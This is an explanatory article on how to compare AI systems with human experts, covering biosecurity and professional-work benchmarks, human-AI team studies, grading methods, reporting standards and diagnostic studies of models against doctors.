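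Newer models have outscored the remaining 6% of experts. In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped develop the test, ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on it. The model scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outperformed them all. Many of the experts had answered only some of the questions, so their individual scores are imprecise. On another SecureBio test, the only expert who outscored GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions. Experts who answer few questions can score high by luck, which usually makes the top human score harder to beat.

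Zhang and colleagues gave novices up to 90 minutes for each VCT question. The novices scored 5.1% with web search alone and 27.7% with LLMs, above the experts' 22.2%. The table compares these results with those on two similar tests, one on dangerous human pathogens and one on molecular biology methods. The novices used models from 2025.

| Test | Experts with web search | Novices with LLMs | GPT-5.5 alone |
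|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.2% | 27.7% | 52.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.0% | 41.3% | 64.7% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.5% | 25.3% | 56.2% |

The columns are not exactly comparable, partly because the novices answered only 60 of the VCT's 322 questions and had at least three times as long per question as the experts. More importantly, no experts with LLMs took part. The results show that on some written tests an LLM can more than make up for a lack of training, but not that training is useless to someone who has an LLM. An expert might use the same LLM much better than a novice, or might reject its correct answers more often.

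A written test may also exaggerate how much AI assistance helps in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices did physical laboratory work. Access to LLMs didn't improve completion of the main sequence of tasks, but so few people in either group completed it that the trial could easily have missed an effect. The LLMs did help with growing cells, one of the individual tasks. Participants who used the LLMs more did not perform better.

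### AI alone, expert alone, expert with AI

An expert who is allowed to use the AI under test could match its score by copying all its answers. But people with AI help often score lower than the AI alone, because they reject some of its correct answers.

The bridge example shows how this happens. The AI is right about 84 photographs and the engineer about 80, including 11 of the 16 that the AI gets wrong. So both are right about 69, only the AI about 15, only the engineer about 11, and neither about 5. They disagree about 15 + 11 = 26 photographs. If the engineer sees the AI's answers and reconsiders only these disagreements, the final score is 69 plus the number the engineer settles correctly. Always following the AI gives 69 + 15 = 84. Tossing a coin gives 82 on average, which is better than the engineer alone but worse than the AI alone. Perfect choices would give 95. The median specialist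 scored 86 with the AI's answer on the screen, which corresponds to 17 correct choices out of 26.

To measure all of this, a study needs three groups of results, or arms: the AI alone, the expert alone and the expert with the AI. The difference between each pair of arms measures something different.

| Difference | Bridge example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone minus expert alone | 84 − 80 = 4 | The gain from replacing the expert with the AI |
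| Expert with AI minus expert alone | 86 − 80 = 6 | The gain from giving the expert the AI |
| Expert with AI minus AI alone | 86 − 84 = 2 | The gain from adding the expert to the AI |

Without an AI-alone arm, a study could show that the AI raised experts' scores by six points without revealing that the experts made the AI's answers worse. If the AI alone and the expert with the AI score the same, the expert may have copied every answer, or may have corrected some and spoiled an equal number of others. Testers can tell which happened by recording the answers the expert changed. Reviewers who correct AI output also find it hard to know which answers to change.

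### What the three-arm experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that had all three arms. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and provided 370 comparisons. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation of performance and applied a small correction, which gives a measure called Hedges' *g*.

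People with AI did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, was better alone, with an average *g* of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). So if only accuracy mattered, it would have been better on average to use the more accurate one alone.

The result depended strongly on whether the humans or the AI performed better alone. When the humans were better, the combination outperformed them by a *g* of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination underperformed it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. The AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI. It was also 73% accurate at classifying images of birds, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that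 people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This fits the results, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

If the explanation is right, experts will find it harder to add anything as AI systems improve. In a trial of physicians using GPT-4, the AI alone also outscored the physicians who used it. But the meta-analysis doesn't show that this is inevitable. The experiments' results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case. Most of the tasks required a choice between fixed options. For tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, the average *g* against the better of the two was 0.19, though this could be due to chance. That benchmark is also slightly too demanding, because luck helps determine which of the two looks better. The 0.64 against the humans alone, however, may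 be too high, since there were signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

The participants also had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same studies. A typical one consisted of a single session with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, the average *g* against the better of the human or the AI alone was 0.12, compared with −0.17 without feedback. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with an average of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

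These estimates are uncertain, and no study in the set measured the effect of feedback by giving it to only some participants. Still, they are a reason not to assume that experts who have used an AI for months would do as badly as people using it for the first time. How much experts learn on the job depends on whether they find out about their mistakes. A doctor who soon receives a laboratory result gets useful feedback, while a bridge inspector may wait years for it.

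### Which AI the expert may use

Giving the expert the same AI tests whether a person can improve on that system's answers. If engineers already use last year's model, testing them with it instead shows whether the new model exceeds current practice. Suppose they score 86 with the old model and the new one scores 90 alone. The new model is better than today's assisted engineers, but they might score 93 after switching to it. If the older model is better at this task, the engineers could beat the new one by copying the older model's answers, so the testers should also report the older model's score alone.

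A baseline with ordinary web search is meant to show what people can do without an AI assistant, but search engines now often display AI-written summaries. Zhang and colleagues told participants without LLMs to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves these summaries out. The tools available to the group with LLMs changed when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through the study. Few participants used it, and it had no significant effect on the results. Still, the "experts with AI" comparator can change during a long study.

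Chess is the best-known case of people and computers doing better together. In the mid-2000s, strong players assisted by chess engines could beat engines playing alone. The evidence that they still can is weak. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, allows engines, and the top players use them. Slashdot's *Why Correspondence Chess Is Still Popular Among Elite Players* (2022) reports that 119 of the 136 games in the 32nd world championship were draws, and that the decisive games sometimes resulted from human error. In *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a forum discussion, one commenter argues that engines play little better after ten hours than after ten minutes, whereas people can improve. If so, long games would give people their best chance of adding something. The championship can't show whether they do, because every player could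 use an engine and no engine competed alone. The frequent draws could mean that the humans contributed nothing, or that both players were too strong to lose.

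## How should the comparison be run, scored and reported?

In the bridge test, crews opened up every bridge, so the reference answers didn't depend on the engineers' opinions. If nobody could open the bridges, the testers might instead use the majority vote of the seven engineers as the reference answer. The vote is right about 92 of the 100 bridges, but it would score 100 by definition. An AI that is right about every bridge would score only 92, because it disagrees with the vote on the eight bridges the vote gets wrong. The best engineer, who is right about 90 bridges, could score 98 by sharing all eight of the majority's mistakes, and would then rank above the perfect AI.

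When expert consensus supplies the reference answers, a score can show that an AI agrees with that consensus more often than individual experts do, but not that it beats the consensus. The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI if the experts' votes helped decide the reference answers. SQuAD1.1, a reading comprehension test, avoided this by treating one person's answer as the human result and other people's answers as the reference. But an individual can then lose points for a reasonable answer that the others didn't give, and Declerck and colleagues think the method probably underestimated human performance.

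Reference answers can also be wrong. Declerck and colleagues found a SuperGLUE item that asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The accompanying passage explains that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the reference answer is "true". A person who reads the passage carefully loses a point, while a system trained on similar items may have picked up accidental patterns that lead it to the expected answer.

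### Certifying an AI without the true answers

Researchers can sometimes show that an AI beats the average human without knowing any of the true answers. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) explain how to do this for tasks that sort items into categories, in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*. They imagine an *oracle* that always gives the true answer. Nobody can consult it, but how often people agree with each other limits how often they can agree with the oracle.

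Suppose two annotators (people who label the test items) are each right with probability p. The first assumption is that when one of them is right, the other is at least as likely to be right as usual. Both are then right with a probability of at least p². They agree whenever both are right, and sometimes also when they make the same mistake, so:

agreement ≥ p², and therefore p ≤ √agreement

For a larger group, Xu and colleagues average the agreement over all pairs of annotators, counting each annotator's agreement with themselves as 100%. The square root of that average is an upper bound on the annotators' average accuracy.

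The AI's rate of agreement with the humans' combined answer is a lower bound on its true accuracy, assuming that on items where the combined answer is wrong, the AI is more likely to give the true answer than any particular wrong one. When scored against the combined answer on those items, the AI loses at least as many points for giving the true answer as it gains for repeating the humans' mistake. If this lower bound is above the humans' upper bound, the AI is more accurate than the average annotator.

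For example, suppose there are three annotators and any two of them agree on 81% of items. The average over all nine pairings, including each annotator paired with themselves, is (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.81) / 9 = 0.873, so the bound is √0.873 = 93.5%. An AI that agrees with the majority vote on 95% of items has beaten the average annotator. One that agrees on 92% may have too, but that can't be shown by this method. Leaving out the self-pairings gives a tighter bound of √0.81 = 90%, which the second AI exceeds, but this bound is only guaranteed if the annotators are equally accurate.

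Xu and colleagues applied the method to published results. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the tighter human bound was 90.4%, and the best model agreed with the combined labels on 91.9% of 10,000 items. On a test of whether sentences are positive or negative, the bound was 96.0% and the best model reached 97.1%. Xu and colleagues' confidence that the model was really better was over 99.9% for SNLI, but only 62% for the second test, which had only 1,821 items, even with the tighter bound.

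The assumption about the AI is the weak point. An AI trained on engineers' past verdicts could learn their misconceptions and match the vote on all 100 bridges. The method would then put its accuracy at 100%, when it is really 92%. Both assumptions held when Xu and colleagues tested them on generated pictures. But people and models only had to identify the most common colour or shape, which gives a model little opportunity to learn human misconceptions. They recommend collecting a small set of true answers wherever possible to check the assumptions. The certificate also covers only the average annotator, so it can't show that an AI beats the annotators' vote or a specialist.

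### Reference answers from outside the expert pool

To show that an AI beats expert consensus, testers need reference answers from another source. They can check forecasts against what happens, although one event reveals little about whether 70% was a good estimate. A biopsy, the laboratory examination of a tissue sample, can show whether a shadow on a scan was cancer. But a pathologist still has to interpret the sample, and doctors rarely take one from a patient whose scan looks healthy, so the comparison may leave out cancers that every doctor missed.

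Software tests check whether a program produces the right output, but only in the situations the test's writer thought of. Proof-checking software can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, so experts don't need to judge the argument. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended.

### Blind preference grading

When a task has no single right answer, such as writing a business plan or making a slide deck, testers can show experts a human's work and an AI's work, without revealing who made each, and ask which is better. The AI's *win rate* is the share of these comparisons in which the experts pick its work.

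OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses this method. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each based on real work by a professional. These professionals had 14 years of experience on average, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the AI's work with the human's, spending over an hour on each comparison. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

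Counting ties this way favours the AI. If an AI wins 30% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 50%, it reaches 50% "wins or ties", which looks like parity, but the human reaches 70% by the same measure. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* described the 47.6% as how often the AI did better than an expert, although that figure includes ties.

Newer models have passed 50%. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discusses a win rate of 70.9%, and the top model in updated GDPval results won or tied roughly 74% of the time. OpenAI's September 2026 launch results for GPT-6 Astra include no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own adaptation of GDPval and reports the results in Elo points, the rating system from chess. Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which under the standard Elo formula means graders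 would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. This comparison doesn't show whether either model is better than a professional.

### What a win rate measures

On each GDPval task, the comparator is the one professional whose work the graders saw. If every piece of work had a single measurable quality and graders never made mistakes, an AI's win rate against randomly chosen experts would be the share of experts it outperforms, and a win rate of 50% would put it level with the median expert. But GDPval required its professionals to have strong résumés with a history of recognition and promotion, so they were not a random sample.

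Graders also make mistakes. If they identify the better work 80% of the time, an AI that does better than the expert on every task wins only 80% of comparisons, and one that does worse on every task still wins 20%. An AI that does better on 90% of tasks wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Two such graders would agree with each other 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time if their mistakes were independent, which is close to the 71% agreement that Patwardhan and colleagues found. So GDPval's win rates may understate how often the better model's work is better. But the graders may have disagreed because they had different priorities, in which case no single verdict is correct.

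A win rate also doesn't measure the size of each win or loss. An AI that beats the expert by one point on seven tasks and loses by ten points on three has a win rate of 70%, but its average score is 2.3 points below the expert's. A high win rate can show that an AI outperforms the best individual only if that person supplied the human work.

Style can affect the result too. Patwardhan and colleagues hid the models' names but left their writing unchanged, so graders could sometimes have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 came first overall and stood out for formatting and layout, while GPT-5 stood out for following instructions and calculating correctly. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work, including the layout, raised its win rate by five percentage points.

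Clear formatting is part of a professional's job, so graders should give it some weight. However, they may mistake polish or length for substance. Testers can check for this by measuring how well differences in word count, readability and the number of headings predict the graders' choices, a method described in *JudgmentBench* (2026). They can also adjust scores for length, as OpenAI does on HealthBench Professional, a medical test.

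### Preferences, rubrics and AI judges

Graders agree much more often when they check specific requirements. The usual measure of agreement is *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts chose between pairs of research reports and agreed 71.4% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, this is a kappa of (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.43. In *MKA* (2026), a test of professional tasks, experts instead used a rubric, a list of criteria such as correct values and required fields, and their kappa was 0.996.

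Graders can agree closely and still be measuring the wrong thing. In *JudgmentBench*, people judged pairs of outputs that the researchers had designed to differ in quality. They favoured the better output 67% of the time when they compared the two directly, but only 54% of the time when they scored each with a rubric. Rubrics suit work with definite requirements, while direct comparison may be better at detecting quality that is hard to express as written criteria.

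Because expert grading is expensive, some testers use an AI as the judge. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes an AI judge for GDPval tasks that agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. That is about as often as GDPval's experts agreed with each other, but with so few comparisons the true rate could easily be 60% or 85%. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts 66% of the time, and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts as graders.

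### What a report on human performance should include

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, assessed 115 human baselines for general-purpose AI models against a checklist of recommendations they derived from research on measurement and AI evaluation. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough for robust comparisons between people and AI, despite frequent claims of "super-human" performance.

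*STREAM (ChemBio)* cites their work repeatedly and has two levels of requirements for a human baseline:

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert pool and sample size | Number of people, their qualifications and specific field | How the testers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Results and uncertainty | A suitable summary statistic | A confidence interval or similar measure, and the reason for choosing the statistic |
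| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, and the time people actually spent |

Developers also have to disclose important differences between the human test and the AI test, such as experts answering only questions in their own field.

Following Wei and colleagues, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends a power calculation, which estimates how many participants a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. In the hypothetical pool of experts with an average accuracy of 70%, scores on 100 cases had a standard deviation of about 6.8 points. With five experts, the 95% margin of error on the average score is 1.96 × 6.8 / √5, or about six points either way. Reducing it to two points takes about 45 experts. Reducing the uncertainty in the AI's own score requires more cases, because adding experts does not affect it.

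Bored or badly paid participants may not show what people can do. Declerck and colleagues found that the human participants in one SuperGLUE task earned an average of $3.60 an hour, and suggest that this may partly explain why AI systems beat them. They recommend better pay and training, in keeping with the effort developers put into improving their systems. They also want testers to publish every participant's answers. Readers could then calculate the median, the best score and the majority vote themselves, which is especially useful for choosing a comparator.

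### Outdated and poorly described AI models

An outdated AI model gives the experts an unfair advantage, just as a weak human baseline gives the AI one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models. Where there was enough data, it compared the models in each paper with the most capable model publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

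The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But only 18.4% of the papers with available full text gave the date of testing, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated most of them. Among 746 papers that gave the date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The 10.45-point gap may partly reflect errors in the estimated dates. Researchers who report dates may also be more careful to test recent models.

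Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the specific models tested. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, but only 21.2% of full-text articles on such models disclosed whether this feature was on. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, to fill these gaps. They didn't rerun any of the studies, so the audit doesn't show how many conclusions would change with a newer model.

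Testing an outdated model matters most when the experts win, because a newer model might have beaten them. If the older model outperformed the experts, its successors probably would too, though Astra's lower rating on the GDPval adaptation shows that this isn't certain.

### Pass standards instead of human baselines

Some testers deliberately leave out a human baseline. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) introduce MBABench-2.0, in which AI agents build 101 financial spreadsheets from scratch. They estimate that the hardest would take a person with at least three years' experience 33 hours. A spreadsheet passes if every final calculation is correct and it violates at most eight of the 105 to 126 criteria that apply to it, with stricter limits for the more important criteria.

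The best agent passed 16% of the tasks. The true rate may be lower, because the AI judge missed 11% of the violations that human experts found. One task required a daily model of a company's finances over ten years and answers to 130 questions. Only one agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in the Cowork app, answered them all correctly. It still failed because its spreadsheet had fixed dates and broke when important inputs changed substantially, which checking only the answers would not have revealed.

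Poeltl and colleagues argue that a professional standard should reflect what the work requires, regardless of what share of people meet it. A human pass rate would also depend on the participants' experience, how much time they had and whether a colleague reviewed their work, and there is no generally accepted choice for any of these. A reliable baseline would require several qualified people for each task, which would be expensive.

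The argument about standards is convincing for a firm that wants to know whether it can use an AI's spreadsheet without correcting it. But the firm can't tell from the 16% whether the AI is better than its own analysts, whose first drafts might pass 60% of the time or 5%. The benchmark includes a correct solution to every task, so the tasks are possible. But those solutions don't show how often one person working alone would pass, because they went through several stages of review and the researchers modified some of them to show that particular criteria were achievable.

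The lack of a canonical setting is a weaker reason to omit a human baseline, because the AI agents don't have one either. Pass rates for the same model varied drastically with the software around it, so Poeltl and colleagues reported results for more than 20 combinations of model and software. They could do the same for people by testing junior and senior analysts, with and without review. Cost is a better reason. *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows developers to omit a human baseline on these grounds if they explain why and provide another reference point. Comparing a model only with other models can make a concerning level of ability look unremarkable as those models improve. A fixed pass standard avoids this problem.

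MBABench-2.0 supports the claim that AI agents rarely produce spreadsheets of professional quality unaided. Without a human sample, it does not support a claim that agents do better or worse than professionals. Even a small sample of professionals working on a dozen tasks could distinguish a professional pass rate of 20% from one of 90%.

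## Does AI outperform doctors?

Recent language models have diagnosed written cases more accurately than most of the doctors who attempted them. But those doctors were mostly generalists who worked alone and never met the patient. Specialists and groups of doctors are harder to outperform, and the best-known studies don't include hospital teams.

### Two physicians and 76 emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 models on teaching cases and on the records of 76 real patients who went to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. The comparators were two attending physicians, fully trained doctors who take final responsibility for patients. Both practised internal medicine, which covers most non-surgical illness in adults.

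The o1 model and the two physicians read each patient's notes at triage, when a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor, again after an emergency doctor had seen the patient, and again on admission to a ward or intensive care. Each time, they listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other internists, who had worked out the final diagnosis from the patient's full record, scored the lists without knowing which ones came from the model. When asked to guess, they mostly said they couldn't tell. A list counted as correct if it included the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

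| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 of 76 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| After the emergency doctor | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

The model led at every stage, but on admission it was only two patients ahead of Physician 1, and the differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages. A critic writing as allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, takes this to mean that the model's advantage shrinks as information accumulates. The gap may have narrowed for a simpler reason. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the preprint of the study, explain that the admission notes included the treating doctors' own assessment and plan, so the model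 and both physicians could all draw on them.

Two physicians are too few to show where o1 ranks among doctors. An AI that is more accurate than a share *q* of internists has a *q*² chance of beating two chosen at random, ignoring luck in the test itself. An AI level with the median internist would beat both 25% of the time, and one better than 70% of internists would do so about half the time. The two physicians' scores differed by nine points at the second and third stages, so the gap between o1 and the physicians might have been quite different with another pair. Neither physician specialised in emergency medicine.

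The study claims a baseline of hundreds of physicians in total. Most of them come from one earlier study, in which 553 practitioners estimated the probability of disease in five primary care cases. More than half were residents, who are still in specialist training, and 61 were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The preprint reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment", but the journal version dropped "superhuman" from its title and acknowledges that o1's improvement over earlier models was not always robust.

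In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, experts praised the blinded design but questioned how widely the result applies. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey noted that the task was to give a second opinion from written notes, not to make decisions in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that the study did not analyse which patients the model got wrong. If its errors were concentrated among older patients, for example, a good average would hide that.

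### Doctors with GPT-4

According to allenlimd, the most quoted result of the *Science* study is a median score of 89% for o1-preview, an early version of o1, against 34% for physicians who could use conventional resources, such as internet searches and a medical reference service. The scores come from five written cases about management, which means deciding what to do next for a patient, such as which tests to order. The physicians had answered the same cases in an earlier randomised trial, *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025), in which half of the 92 participants could also use GPT-4.

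*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier, similar trial with six diagnostic cases and 50 generalist physicians. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview both sets of cases. All the scores below are medians.

| Cases | Doctors with conventional resources | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone | o1-preview alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six diagnostic cases | 74% | 76% | 92% | 97% |
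| Five management cases | 34% | 41% | 42% | 89% |

On the diagnostic cases, access to GPT-4 raised the doctors' median score by only two points, which could easily be chance. Yet the same model scored 92% when the researchers prompted it, so the doctors missed most of the possible benefit. On the management cases, the gain was seven points, and doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. Xing suggests that these doctors may have deferred to the AI without realising it. That may be right for management, but it is hard to reconcile with the diagnostic trial, where deferring to GPT-4 would have raised the doctors' scores considerably.

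The doctors never had access to o1-preview, so these scores leave open how well they would do with it.

The size of the 55-point gap is also doubtful. The scoring guide for the management cases mostly adds points for correct items and rarely subtracts any for unnecessary ones. On a question about unexplained weight loss, allenlimd counts 19 points across 22 items, and a scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns the same single point as asking whether the patient can afford food. A doctor who names the three most useful tests will score far below a model that lists thirty. GPT-4 got only 42% under the same guide, so not every language model scores well on it. But o1-preview's answers may have been longer as well as better, and different people graded them.

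The model's lead was smaller or uncertain on measures where a long list helps less. It was not significantly better than attending physicians or residents at including the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. On the six diagnostic cases, it scored an estimated 20 points higher than doctors with conventional resources, but with so few cases the true difference could be anywhere from zero to 41 points.

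### Generalists on the hardest published cases

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has produced the most lopsided scores. The software makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one challenges the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks for mistakes.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested AI and doctors on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The AI or the doctor then asks questions and orders tests, and a separate language model with the full case file reveals only what they ask for. If the file doesn't contain a test result, this model invents a plausible one. Another model then compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

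The human participants were 21 physicians from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They attempted only the 56 most recent cases, about 36 each, with no time limit, and averaged 11.8 minutes per case. They weren't allowed to use search engines, language models or any other outside source. Their average accuracy was 19.9%. MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3 model, reached 80% while ordering slightly cheaper tests than the doctors did. Its most accurate setting, which combined several panels, reached 85.5%.

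o3 got 78.6% without the imaginary panel, so the panel explains very little of the difference between the AI and a single doctor. Comparing the two is therefore less unfair than it may seem. The panel mainly reduced the cost of testing, from $7,850 per case to about $2,400.

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that the doctors worked without the textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues they would normally consult, and that 21 generalists are too few for broad conclusions. The small number is the lesser problem, because chance differences between generalists would move an average of 21 people by a few points, not by 60. The restrictions and the choice of generalists are more serious because they could lower every participant's score.

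Nori and colleagues reply that the cases are available online, so anyone with a search engine could have found the answers, and that some search engines now offer AI-written summaries. These reasons justify banning open web search, but not printed textbooks. They chose generalists because the cases range across all of medicine, which no single doctor could master. They acknowledge that a generalist might refer such patients to specialists, and call their human results a first approximation. They leave open whether an AI with both breadth and depth should be compared with an individual doctor or a whole hospital team.

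A later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, gave the doctors reference materials. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that generalists working individually with these materials scored 36%, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. The doctors' score was 16 points higher than in the preprint, which suggests that the objection about aids was partly right, though other changes in the study may also have contributed. The remaining gap of 47 points is still large. GPT-5 alone scored 78.9%, so the underlying model again accounted for most of the result.

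The comparison still left out specialists and medical teams, who normally handle such cases. The published diagnosis comes from the patient's own hospital, so the doctors there score 100% by definition, much as the human panel did on ARC-AGI-2. They had days or weeks, real tests and each other's help. Their 100% is too generous a baseline, because the journal has little reason to publish a case that nobody solved, but it means that a hospital team can diagnose every one of these patients.

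The cases also favour the AI because none of the patients is healthy or has a trivial complaint, so the test can't measure false alarms. Family doctors are usually right to expect a common illness, but that habit lowers their scores on cases chosen for their difficulty.

The *Science* version added emergency patients, on whom MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that all of these patients were admitted to hospital, had an identifiable complaint and received a final diagnosis, so they don't represent everyone who comes to an emergency department. When clinicians reviewed 71 of the records, they corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, or 18%. Such errors could have distorted the scores, but probably not enough to put the doctors ahead. Even if the doctors' correct answers had been marked wrong in 18% of all cases, their true score would be only about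 65%.

For a remote clinic without specialists, a generalist working alone is the right comparator, and MAI-DxO's results are very encouraging if they carry over to ordinary patients. Nori and colleagues stress remote and under-resourced settings for the same reason. In a large city hospital, the alternative to the AI is referral to a specialist. If a generalist sends 90% of these patients to the right specialist, the specialists would have to diagnose about 92% of those patients correctly to match the AI's 83%. The studies included no specialists, so they can't be used to estimate how accurate specialists are.

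### Specialists, average and best

Older research suggests that the result can depend on whether AI is compared with generalists or specialists. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) combined 83 studies published up to June 2024. It found no significant difference in accuracy between AI models and non-expert physicians (*p* = 0.93), but the models were significantly less accurate than experts, by about 16 percentage points (*p* = 0.007).

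The *p* of 0.93 means that a difference at least as large as the one observed would be very common if the models and the non-experts were equally good. It doesn't prove that they were. The estimated difference was less than one point, but its 95% confidence interval extended about 15 points in either direction.

These results don't reflect current AI, because the studies predate even o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, and include models that scored far below it. The gap between non-experts and experts is more durable than the AI's position relative to them, because it depends on the doctors and not on the AI. If specialists are still about 15 points better than generalists on a typical diagnostic test, an AI that leads generalists by 10 points could be behind specialists. An AI that leads generalists by 47 points would probably be ahead of specialists too, unless specialists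 have a much larger advantage on very hard cases, which is where one would expect it.

An AI can outperform the average specialist without outperforming the best. *Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues, 2019) compared an AI system with 101 radiologists who had read 2,652 breast X-ray examinations in nine earlier studies. The system scored 0.840 on the AUC, the ranking measure from the CAMELYON16 contest, and the radiologists averaged 0.814, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The system scored higher than 62 of the 101 radiologists.

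The AI was about as good as the average radiologist and better than most, but 39 radiologists did at least as well. A patient whose X-ray went to one of the best readers would have gained nothing from having the AI read it instead. We can't say which radiologist was the best, because they read different examinations and luck affected their scores. But luck is unlikely to explain all 39 scores at or above the AI's level.

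Nori and colleagues provide a more recent comparison of average and best physicians, in a study of language models. Their best physician diagnosed 41% of the cases correctly, about twice the average of 19.9%. If all 21 physicians had been equally skilled and had each attempted 36 cases, luck alone would have given the top scorer about 32%. The best physician was therefore probably better than average, though perhaps not by 21 points. Choosing the best physician instead of the average doesn't change the verdict in this study, because even GPT-4o, a weaker model, got 49.3%.

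### Pooled diagnoses

Doctors in these studies worked separately, but a patient can benefit from several of them. The Human Diagnosis Project is an online platform where doctors and medical students solve each other's cases. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) used its data in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians vs Individual Physicians* to measure accuracy when a computer merges several people's lists of possible diagnoses. A list counted as correct if its top three included the right diagnosis. Individuals were right 62.5% of the time, and groups of nine were right 85.6% of the time. Specialists working alone on cases in their own field were right 66.3% of the time, so merging several opinions helped much more than finding one specialist.

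Pooling is especially helpful for open questions, because there are many possible wrong answers to split the vote. Condorcet showed that in a yes-or-no vote, people who are usually wrong do even worse as a group. But suppose that five people each name a disease, that each is right 40% of the time, and that no two ever make the same mistake. The right answer wins if at least two people give it, which happens 66% of the time. If only one person gives it, all five answers differ, and a random choice among them is right a fifth of the time, which adds about 5 percentage points. The group is right about 71% of the time, even though each member is usually wrong.

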